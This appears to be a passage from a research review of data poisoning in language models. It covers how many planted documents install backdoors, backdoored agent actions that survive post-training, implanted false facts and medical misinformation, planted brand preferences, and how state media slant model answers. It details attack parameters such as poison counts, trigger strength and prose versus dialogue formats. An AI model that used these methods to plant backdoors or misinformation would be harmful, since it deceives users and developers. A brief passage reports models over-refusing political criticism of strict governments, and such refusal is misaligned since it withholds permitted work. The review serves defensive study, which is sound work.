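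The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. With a language-switching trigger, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 planted examples to reach 80% success, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In formulas fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number needed barely grows with the dataset's size, rising roughly as the logarithm of its logarithm. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same points.

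The number of examples needed varies with the learning rate and the behaviour being planted. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, the number needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20 to 90. In 161 fine-tuning runs, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (*SilentCall*, 2026) found that a backdoor involving harmful actions again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data, but it never took hold with fewer than 750.

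### Why the count may matter more than the share

The experiments measured that the count matters more than the share, but they did not establish why. One likely explanation is that ordinary text never contains the trigger, so it never contradicts the lesson. Suppose a very simple model predicted what follows a phrase by counting what had followed it in training. If k planted documents and c ordinary documents contain the phrase, its estimate for the planted continuation is

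k ÷ (k + c)

For a rare trigger, c is zero and the estimate is 1, whether the rest of the collection holds a billion tokens or a trillion. If the trigger is a common phrase, c grows with the collection, so the attacker has to plant more documents to keep the estimate the same.

The explanation is incomplete because a neural network is not a table of counts. By that logic, 100 documents, or even one, should work. Clean text should also be irrelevant, but all training changes the same weights, and in the Pythia experiments further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

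General damage to a model, without a targeted backdoor, follows a different rule. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), the loss of quality in a model's predictions on ordinary text rises approximately as a power of the poison rate, the share of training text that is corrupted. This fits the counting argument, since corrupted text without a trigger competes with clean text over the same predictions.

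*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) explains mathematically how a stronger trigger can make up for fewer poisoned examples. It analyses a very small classifier in which an attacker controls a share π of one class of training examples and marks them with a trigger of strength α. If the classifier can only weigh fixed features of its input, success depends on πα², so an attacker who cuts the share by a factor of 100 must make the trigger ten times stronger. If the classifier can learn new features, as modern networks do, success depends on πα⁴, and the trigger needs to be only about 3.2 times stronger. Experiments on synthetic data and small images showed that attackers have the same advantage when networks learn features.

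This theory helps explain why a backdoor takes so few poisoned documents, but it does not predict that the number stays constant. Even in the favourable case, a smaller share of poisoned documents requires a somewhat stronger trigger. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger for every model, and the backdoor did not weaken even though the poisoned share fell by a factor of about 22.

### What survives post-training

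Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor in pretrained models and did not put those 72 models through realistic post-training. The strongest evidence that a more dangerous backdoor can survive such training comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents, models that carry out actions on a user's computer as well as writing text. The researchers planted a harmful action in the pretraining data of models of three sizes, then trained the models as agents on clean data, in stages modelled on Olmo 3's post-training.

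The planted action survived, and its success rate rose with the agent's size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. These figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries produced the action, so an agent could reach 92.7% with only about an 8% chance on each independent try. The measure still makes sense for a widely used agent, since an attacker may need only one success. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the action in at most 0.06% of tries, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tests.

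Plain prose stating a rule worked much better than sample dialogues showing the behaviour. At the largest size, prose achieved 92.7% and dialogues only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues conjecture that models learn a habit of response from dialogues, which later training on clean dialogues overwrites, but learn something closer to a fact from prose, which the later training leaves in place. The difference matters for defence even if they are wrong about the cause, because ordinary prose is harder to filter out.

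The headline result took far more than 250 documents. Planted text made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or about 500,000 documents. At the odds Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to get that many into a training set. With a different type of trigger, the success rate at the largest model size was only 10.5%. The researchers also tried 2,500 documents with that type, and the action appeared on 1.4% of prompts. But that was a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much planted text had a lower rate, 0.8%, so differences between rates this low are mostly noise. All three model sizes trained on the same amount of text, so the study does not test whether harmful actions depend on the number of planted documents or on their share of the training text.

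Post-training seems most likely to remove a backdoor when it trains directly against the planted behaviour. Zhang, Rando and colleagues used safety training that taught models to refuse harmful requests, which removed the backdoor meant to make them comply. The training didn't address gibberish, and the backdoor meant to produce it survived. Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching models to answer German questions in English. As few as 100 examples cut the backdoor's success to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in Pythia. However, Hubinger and colleagues reported evidence against a simple rule in 2024, when their backdoors survived safety training, especially in larger models, though they had installed them by fine-tuning and not through pretraining data.

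### Larger models, shorter texts and ordinary claims

The 250-document result has not been tested at the scale of the leading models. The largest model in the study trained on 260 billion tokens, and Olmo 3 on up to 23 times as many, so applying the result to Olmo 3 means extrapolating about as far again as the whole range the experiment covered. Backdoors can take hold at larger scales. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) planted the harmless language-switching triggers that Lasnier and colleagues later studied in models trained on 2–4 trillion tokens. In the largest, with 24 billion weights, the triggers worked about 99% of the time, but each had 25,600 training examples, roughly a hundred times 250. *Apertus* (2025) used far fewer examples in a large open model. It included 50 harmless conversations twice each in pretraining so that researchers could study whether the behaviours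 last through post-training.

It is also unclear whether to count documents or tokens. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the planted comments in the previous section averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 such comments would contain about 3% as much planted text as the experiment. Short comments might still be enough if a model mainly needs separate encounters with the trigger, but if it needs a certain volume of text, the estimate of 190,000 pages is far too low. Anthropic argues that the exact number matters less to attackers than getting any page they control into the training data, since an attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could simply make it longer.

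The count rule is harder to apply to opinions and facts than to triggers, because ordinary text also discusses them. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that implanting a false fact by further training typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and that adding more continued to help. Zhang, Rando and colleagues changed models' answers without a trigger by poisoning 0.1% of the training data, the smallest share they tried for this attack. If the counting argument is right, a false claim about a well-covered subject should need more planted text as the training set grows. In a data void, where almost nothing contradicts the claim, a fixed number of documents might be enough, as it is for a trigger, but none of these experiments tested that.

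## How false claims change what a model says without a trigger

A false claim about a real subject needs no trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks about that subject. A campaign to influence the public has to work this way, since ordinary users will not type a secret phrase. Unlike a backdoor, however, a false claim has to compete with all the other training text about the subject.

What a model says depends heavily on how often the true and false versions of a claim appear in its training data. It also depends on whether the false documents agree with one another, how well the false claim fits what the model has already learned, and how varied the documents are.

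### Consistent and inconsistent errors

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether training favours correct answers when incorrect ones are equally common. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random. In another, every error for a given type of problem followed the same false rule, so the wrong answers were consistent with one another.

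Researchers usually test a model's preference by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. This comparison can mislead. Suppose a model has learned only that half the solutions are correct, and that an error can take ten forms. It gives the correct answer 50% and each wrong answer 5%, so the correct answer wins every comparison even though the model has no preference for correct solutions. Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could produce:

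share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

In a model with 86 million weights, the correct answer's share was 59.0% against random errors. The usual comparison would have suggested a much stronger preference, 87.4%. Against a consistent false rule the share was 48.8%, or 49.3% when both answers had the same length, so the correct answer had no advantage. Models with up to 3.08 billion weights showed the same contrast, with shares of about 55–57% against random errors and 49–51% against a consistent rule. On the main set of problems, models with fewer than 86 million weights showed no preference for correct answers. Their scores are hard to interpret because very small models also give substantial probability to answers that never appeared in training.

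Krestnikov had expected compression to explain the contrast. Training rewards a model for representing its data compactly, and one false rule takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated mistakes. Two experiments meant to confirm this idea instead became negative controls, which showed how easily the usual comparison produces a spurious effect.

The first experiment used several false rules at once. On the usual comparison, the smallest model's preference for correct answers rose from 47% with one rule to 79% with two and 90% with ten, but the correct answer's share of the total probability was 47.9%, 47.8% and 38.7%. The preference rose only because adding rules divided the false probability among more answers. The second experiment used a single false rule that depended on a table of constants, and lengthened the table from 1 entry to 64. The correct answer's share rose from 55.6%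 to 71.8% when measured against the one wrong answer in the training data, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against every answer the rule could have produced. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that models resist a falsehood more strongly when its description is longer.

Consistency protected most of the false rules in the study, but there was an exception in the second experiment. With one constant, the false rule was completely consistent, yet the correct answer still had a share of 55.6%. This rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the remaining steps correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the result.

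A test on ordinary prose gave a similar result to the main experiment. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text favoured the original paragraph in only 46–49% of cases. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, but if larger models behave similarly, a network of websites that repeats one story should influence them more than the same volume of text telling conflicting stories.

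The text around a claim may matter too, because false statements tend to cluster. Ravfogel and colleagues examined news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. This suggests that a planted claim might influence a model more in an otherwise accurate article than among obvious falsehoods, though the researchers did not test planted text.

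### How much repetition it takes

When all the false text agrees, a model usually favours whichever version is more common. Krestnikov's models favoured the false answer in 72% of cases with three false solutions for every two correct ones, and in 90% with four for every correct one. Random errors had less effect. With four different errors per correct solution, the correct answer still had a share of 36.1%, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

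Those models had no earlier knowledge to overcome. *Misinformation without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) instead tested pretrained models, training them further on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" along with 465 true statements about each country's capital. Two small Qwen models each favoured the false capital in 18 of 33 cases when the text contained 500 false statements per country, and in all 33 when it contained 1,000. Even for facts as well known as national capitals, the result depended largely on the balance of true and false statements in the new text.

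In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the balance of true and false texts more widely. They paired 52 well-known facts with plausible false alternatives, such as the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest animal, and wrote each version in several styles, including news and social media posts. They then trained Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights only on these texts. When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% the rate was 27–33%, and at 90% or more it exceeded 55% in every model. The proportion of unclear answers hardly changed, so the training mostly replaced correct answers with false ones rather than making the models less certain.

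Models often favoured the true answer through a long stretch of training and then switched quickly to the false one. A developer who tests a model shortly before such a switch might see little sign of trouble. When Churina and colleagues asked models trained in English the same questions in Russian, correct answers also became less common, but more of the answers that replaced them were unclear, and fewer were the planted answer, than in English.

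Familiar, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. This does not fit a simple account of competition, since the familiar facts presumably had more support from pretraining. With only 52 facts, it is hard to know how general this pattern is. The training was also extreme because it contained no text on other subjects. A poison ratio of 50% here means that half of the text about a claim is poisoned, which is far easier to achieve on an obscure subject than poisoning half of an entire training set.

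### Plausible and blatant falsehoods

*Believe It or Not* provides the most detailed evidence on plausibility. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, a finished chat model from Meta, on 40,000 AI-written documents supporting a false claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They did this separately for 24 claims of four kinds. In a further test, they planted 20 false claims in a smaller model and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal signals, to distinguish the planted claims from true statements.

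| Kind of claim | Example | Could the probe identify it as false? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Not in three of five cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
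| Blatant falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Yes |

The researchers challenged the trained models in several ways. They told a model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a passage that asserted the claim. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The trained models usually maintained the more plausible claims throughout, often defending them with details from the planted documents. Blatantly false claims held up much less well. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

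A likely reason is that a blatant falsehood conflicts with many other things the model has learned, and challenging the model's answer brings those conflicts into the conversation. A false report about a golfer's career conflicts with little except other reports of the same event. Test results support this explanation: on most of the tests, the probability the model assigned to a false claim before the extra training accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well that training instilled the claim.

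Asking for more reasoning did little to correct the false claims. The researchers planted six of them in Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length before answering, and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. One planted claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F. The model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F was the common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F. The knowledge it used to check its answer included the planted claim.

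A planted claim typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1–5 million tokens, and blatant claims benefited from more. When researchers used 40,000 documents in each case, paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions about the claim. Varied documents worked much better when the claim mattered only indirectly, such as when the model had to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. A campaign that copies one article many times might therefore teach a model to repeat a claim without teaching it to apply the claim elsewhere.

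The apparent authority of the source had little effect. Replacing reputable people and institutions in the documents with fictional ones, or removing them, made no clear difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found in 2024 that models can learn to rely more on documents that look trustworthy. The two findings may be compatible, because the newer study's planted documents did not contradict each other, so training did not push the model to learn which sources were better.

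The conditions in these experiments strongly favored the planted claim. Half of the documents in the extra training supported it, none rebutted it, and this training came after all the model's other training. The number of documents needed here therefore does not show how many a poisoner would have to add among trillions of tokens of pretraining data.

### Small shares of pretraining data

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues tested much lower poison rates by planting AI-written medical falsehoods in the Pile, a widely used open training set, and training models on the result. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where members of the team work, misinformation making up as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medically harmful output. Common benchmarks for medical language models did not distinguish the poisoned models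 from clean ones.

In a training set the size of Olmo 3's, a rate of 0.001% would be 59 million tokens, or about 118,000 documents of 500 tokens each. By comparison, 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor.

Graf and colleagues measured how model size and post-training affect a planted preference that needs no trigger. They added short questions and answers to the training data that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They trained models of five sizes from scratch, each on about 40 tokens per weight, then post-trained them on clean data. To test a model, they took new statements favouring one company, swapped the names, and checked which version the model gave a higher probability. The table gives the rise in preference for the promoted company, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size.

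| Model size (weights) | Before post-training, 0.001% planted | Before, 0.01% planted | Before, 0.1% planted | After post-training, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the two lower rates, planted text had more effect on larger models. Those models also trained on more text, so the same rate meant more planted tokens. Much of the difference disappears when the models are compared by the number of planted tokens. About 260,000 planted tokens moved the 65-million-weight model by 9.5 points, and about 284,000 moved the 709-million-weight model by 11.1, although the larger model trained on eleven times as much text. The match is rougher elsewhere in the table, and the experiment did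 not vary the amount of clean text separately from model size. Still, the results suggest that the absolute amount of planted text may matter for some opinions, as it does for backdoors. Ordinary web pages probably contain few direct comparisons of Citroën and Renault, so there may have been little other text to counteract the planted text.

Post-training removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift at the highest poison rate, and the largest kept 14%. With only 20 new statements for each pair of companies, the remaining 2.6 points could easily be noise.

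Backdoors can follow the opposite pattern. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues described earlier, a planted action with a trigger survived post-training more often in larger models. This may be because post-training contains many ordinary answers that compete with a planted opinion, but none that involve a secret trigger. Larger models might also learn more from the same post-training, which would weaken a planted opinion further. Graf and colleagues did not test either idea.

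They tested whether the format of the planted text explained the fading by writing it as a chatbot conversation, as a labelled question and answer, and as plain text without labels. The effect faded with size in all three formats, and at the largest size the plain version left no positive effect. Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor lasted better when planted in prose than in dialogue, but their prose stated a rule, while the plain version here was still a question and its answer.

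Researchers do not yet know whether post-training generally protects large models from planted opinions. In experiments by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, a similar shift in company preferences survived post-training in models with up to 7 billion weights. The two studies differed in both training data and post-training, and no experiment has established which difference matters.

### From a false answer to a wrong decision

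A model that gives a false answer to a direct question may not rely on that answer in other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game in which a simple program tries to pick a country's capital from eight cards, each showing a city. The program asks the model seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" and then chooses the card that best fits the answers. It always chooses by the same rule, so any change in its choices must come from the model's answers.

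The researchers trained eight models on 1,000 false statements for each targeted country. When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital in 95.8–100% of cases. But in the games, the program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on the same number of true statements. With Llama 3.1 8B, the program chose it in 2.8% of games, compared with 1.1% after training on true statements, although the model favoured the false capital in 99.4% of direct questions.

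The game's design accounts for part of this gap. The correct answers for any two cities differ on four of the seven questions. Barring ties, the false capital can beat the true one only if the model answers at least three of those four questions in its favour. The smallest Qwen model did so 42.4% of the time on any one question, compared with about 28% for clean models. If the four answers were independent, the false capital would win about

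4 × 0.424³ × 0.576 + 0.424⁴ ≈ 0.21, or 21%

of games, close to the observed 21.3%. The same calculation for clean models gives about 7%, and the observed figure was 6.9%. Asking several overlapping questions therefore filtered out much of the false knowledge. A decision that depended on one answer would have had no such protection. Even on a single question, though, the model used the false fact much less often than it repeated it, perhaps because questions about groups of cities looked so different from the sentences in training.

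Counting only how often the program chooses the false capital also understates the damage. With Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, those choices rose by 10.3 points, but the program's accuracy fell by 26.4 points. When some answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the program can choose a third city that appeared in none of the false statements about that country.

Poisoning can also affect decisions when the direct answer is still correct. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest Qwen model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the program switched from the true capital to the false one. For these facts, training had almost eliminated the model's preference for the true answer. A test that records only which answer the model prefers would miss this change.

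General ability tests are no better at revealing the problem. In a separate experiment, a Qwen model with 9 billion weights lost 4.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, after training on false claims about capital cities. A model trained on true claims lost nearly as much, and the 0.3-point difference could be chance. The drop came mainly from the extra training, so it was not a sign that the material was false.

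The doses of false statements were very high, at about 35% of the tokens in the extra training for the two smallest models. The experiment shows how a model's decisions can differ from its direct answers, but it does not predict how often this would happen after poisoning on the open web.

### The arson story without its number

Tian and Rizoiu also studied a piece of real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported on 6 January 2020 that 183 people faced legal action of various kinds over fires, including 24 charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The posts counted all 183 as arson arrests and presented people as arsonists before any court had decided the charges.

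The researchers gave small Qwen models extra training that included 100 passages based on these posts. For other models, they replaced these passages with corrected versions of the posts or unrelated background text. They trained three models in each group and gave each one 12 prompts for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. None of the prompts contained the false claim, and ten did not mention arson.

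In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the false posts said that police had arrested people for arson. Models given neutral text said this in 1 of 36 answers, and those given corrected posts said it in 3 of 36. Thirteen of the 15 false answers were responses to prompts that did not mention arson. The claim appeared most often in briefings, in seven out of nine.

Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave different figures, and one briefing reported that "13 people were arrested for arson". A developer who searched the answers for 183 would have missed more than half of those that told the false story.

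To find out which part of the posts the models learned the story from, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. They asked each model four questions, which gave 12 answers for each combination.

| Number in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 0% |
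| 183 | Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 41.7% |
| 24 | Arrests for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The models learned the story of arson arrests from the wording alone, even when the passages gave the correct number. They could also learn the inflated number without the story. Checking only the figures in a training document or a model's answer would therefore miss the more damaging part of the claim. Psychologists have similarly found that people tend to remember the gist of what they read longer than the exact details.

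The false number became less common in replies even as training on the same material continued. Partway through, models trained on the Facebook posts gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies to questions about how many people police had charged over deliberate fires. By the end they gave it in only three, and most of the earlier replies of 183 had changed to 133. The researchers then checked whether the number in each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true figure of 24 exceeds neither. Wrong results on these checks rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96, because the models had mostly stopped giving 183 but still gave large numbers.

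The false posts do not explain all of those numerical errors. By the end of training, models trained on neutral text produced 68 wrong results out of 96, often giving the same figure of 133, and those trained on corrected posts produced 48. No model in any group gave the correct figure of 24 at that point. The evidence that models learned the arson story from the false posts is stronger, because models trained on neutral text almost never produced it.

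The effect on the story varied widely between training runs, from two of 12 answers to eight, and the study tested only small models and one set of related claims. The false passages made up 1.76% of the extra training, far more than a campaign could expect to reach in a whole pretraining set, but they came to only about 4,500 tokens. False claims typically needed much more text in *Believe It or Not*, a million tokens or more, although the models, training methods and tests were different. A small amount of text may be enough when it arrives late in training and concerns an event about which the model has learned little.

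## State-controlled media in training data

A government can change what language models say about it without trying to. When it publishes large amounts of text for its own citizens, tells newspapers what to print and removes criticism, developers who later collect text from the web get more of the government's version and less of everyone else's. State-controlled text is also unusually consistent, and in Krestnikov's experiments consistent claims competed much better than conflicting ones.

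The main evidence comes from six linked studies that Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues published together in *Nature* in May 2026. One is the memorisation test on propaganda mentioned earlier, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP). Five of the six concern China, where the state controls the press tightly and researchers can trace some of the instructions it gives newspapers.

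### State scripts on the Chinese web

Waight and colleagues started with about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. They added about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas and carries approved news. They then searched for the same wording in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training set derived from Common Crawl.

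A document counted as a match if enough of its five-word sequences also appeared in a state article. Two assistants checked a sample by hand. Of the document-article pairs just above the threshold, one assistant judged that 86% involved copying from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did.

By this measure, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. The rate ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, while documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

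Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer. Most matching pages shared passages with a state article, not its full text, and the researchers think the main cause of this overlap is the spread of standard official language across the Chinese internet. A developer who blocked every government and news site on the researchers' lists would leave most of this text in place.

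The researchers also report that state text is 41 times as common in the dataset as Chinese Wikipedia. That figure compares state text copied anywhere on the web with only the pages hosted by Wikipedia itself. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording with the method they had used for state text, 0.13% of documents matched, which makes state text about 12 times as common as Wikipedia text.

### Phrases that commercial models can complete

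CulturaX contains state text, but commercial models may not have been trained on it. To test whether they were, the team selected the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state media from other Chinese web text. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each phrase, and counted the phrase as memorised if the model's continuation nearly matched the other ten. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They did no better on a comparison set of phrases common across the Chinese web.

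A ten-word test is short, and official Chinese is full of set expressions. One memorised phrase starts with Xi Jinping's name and continues with numbered slogans such as the "Four Consciousnesses", which a model could have picked up from thousands of pages. The comparison phrases were probably in the training data too, so they don't measure how often a model would guess correctly on text it had never seen. Waight and colleagues partly address this by estimating that the state phrases were harder to predict than the comparison phrases. Models could also complete some three-sentence passages chosen at random from widely printed scripts, which is much less likely to be luck.

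### Training a model on scripted news

To test whether state text also changes a model's answers, the team further trained Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta originally trained on very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 scripted articles. It trained other copies on unscripted articles on similar topics from state-controlled newspapers, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. Every copy then went through the same English post-training and answered 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a model without the extra Chinese text.

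After retraining on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. The unscripted news and the web pages shifted answers in the same direction, but less strongly. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

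The comparison with unscripted news suggests that the scripts had an effect beyond that of Chinese news on the same subjects. The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The 80% figure measures how often answers became more favourable, but not by how much. The scripted articles also came at the end of pretraining, when new text has the most influence, and there was little other Chinese text to offset them. The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1, but they do not know how closely either version resembles the training of a commercial model.

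The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. It was weaker in Japanese and weaker still in Korean, which share fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, they should also favour the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English.

### The same question in two languages

Waight and colleagues put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that both in each pair were in the same language, and nine research assistants chose the one more favourable to China without knowing which had originally been in Chinese. They chose the originally Chinese answer 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8%, which is close to chance, for 191 questions on other subjects.

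The team then used language models as judges to compare more systems and more countries. On questions about China, the answer in Chinese was the more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Neither language was clearly more favourable on questions about the United Kingdom and the United States, so writing in Chinese does not make answers more favourable to every government. Several models' answers in Chinese were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea, perhaps because Chinese state media treat both governments as friendly.

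The same difference appeared with real questions. The team used 822 messages that people had sent to ChatGPT and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. They also examined a sample of political requests that Chinese-language users made to ChatGPT. Half were for help writing something, such as a school essay or a work document, and 30% were for information or opinions.

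### Thirty-seven other countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. The researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that each country's own media probably supply much of the text about its politics in that language. They asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

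The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models' answers about its government were in the national language compared with English. In the countries with the freest media, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were slightly more critical. The pattern disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so it does not come from some languages being more positive in general. The pattern mostly held when they compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

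### How the studies support one another

Each study leaves a gap that another helps to fill.

| Finding | What it leaves open | Evidence that helps |
|---|---|---|
| State text is common in CulturaX | Commercial models may not have trained on it | They can complete state phrases |
| Commercial models complete state phrases | Their answers may be unaffected | Scripted news changed Llama 2's answers |
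| Scripted news changed Llama 2's answers | Commercial training is very different | Commercial models show the predicted language gap |
| Commercial models show a language gap | Researchers wrote the questions | The gap also appears with real users' questions |
| The gap appears for China | China may be a special case | 37 other countries fit the pattern |
| Press freedom and answers are correlated | Something else may cause both | The Chinese studies trace a possible cause |

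Waight and colleagues accept that each of the six results has other possible explanations, some of them harmless, but they argue that state control of the media best fits all six.

One alternative explanation is that people writing in Chinese are more favourable to China even when officials have no influence on the text. The Llama 2 experiment suggests that this is part of the explanation, since ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable to China, though the scripts had a larger effect.

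The language of a prompt can also shift a model's political answers where propaganda is an unlikely cause. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral texts on 14 topics in 16 languages, then measured where each neutral text fell between the same model's supporting and opposing texts. The language of the prompt explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model, and the 11 models tended to shift in similar ways. Neither cultural values nor a grouping of countries into civilisations accounted for the pattern. All the models received the same translated prompts, so the wording of the translations may have caused some of it. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) found shifts even between English, Spanish and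 French, but could not determine whether they came from training data, developers' choices or differences between users. A gap between two languages is therefore weak evidence of state influence by itself. The finding that the gap favours governments in proportion to their control of the press is stronger evidence.

Caution about local laws could produce a similar slant. Osmonbekov (2026), in a *Fortune* article on Chinese censorship and AI models, reports that Meta's independent Oversight Board tested ten models with identical requests for political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. In some refusals, a model's reasoning cited laws against insulting a monarch. A model that has learned to avoid such offences may criticise strict governments less, whatever news was in its training data.

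Countries with a freer press also tend to be wealthier and may publish more online, so a correlation across 37 countries cannot easily separate the effects of these factors. The six studies also do not separate the effects of propaganda from those of censorship. The Llama 2 experiment added state text, but no experiment removed criticism from a training set to measure the effect.

### The repeat on 2026 models

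The models in the *Nature* article were out of date by the time it appeared, so the team repeated three of the studies on newer ones. *Cross-National Audit*, on the project's website, describes the repeat of the 37-country study with nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the 37 countries and China, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Every new model was also still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

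The correlation describes averages over many questions, which hide most of the variation between individual answers. The team also dropped questions that a model had refused to answer, whereas the original study had kept them. This matters little for GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5% of the questions, but more for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that refused 33.6%.

A model that is slanted in every language, perhaps because its developer built in censorship, may show little difference between them, so comparing languages can miss the slant. In a separate test for the *Nature* article, DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of questions, in English as well as Chinese.

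The newer models completed far more of the state phrases than the older ones had. Larger models generally memorise more, but *Memorization Evidence*, also on the project's website, lists changes to the test that may have contributed. The team told the newer models to continue the text without comment and allowed them longer replies. It also accepted a match anywhere in the reply, which gave longer replies more chances to match.

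### State media in other languages

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extended the search well beyond China. They extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and its multilingual successor, using a database that rates how much each government controls its media outlets. Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

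In English, the share of state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. This is less alarming than it sounds, because state media of all kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of English pages over the same period. Multiplying the two figures for each year gives the controlled outlets' share of all English pages:

2013: 0.39 × 0.36% ≈ 0.14%

2025: 0.93 × 0.19% ≈ 0.18%

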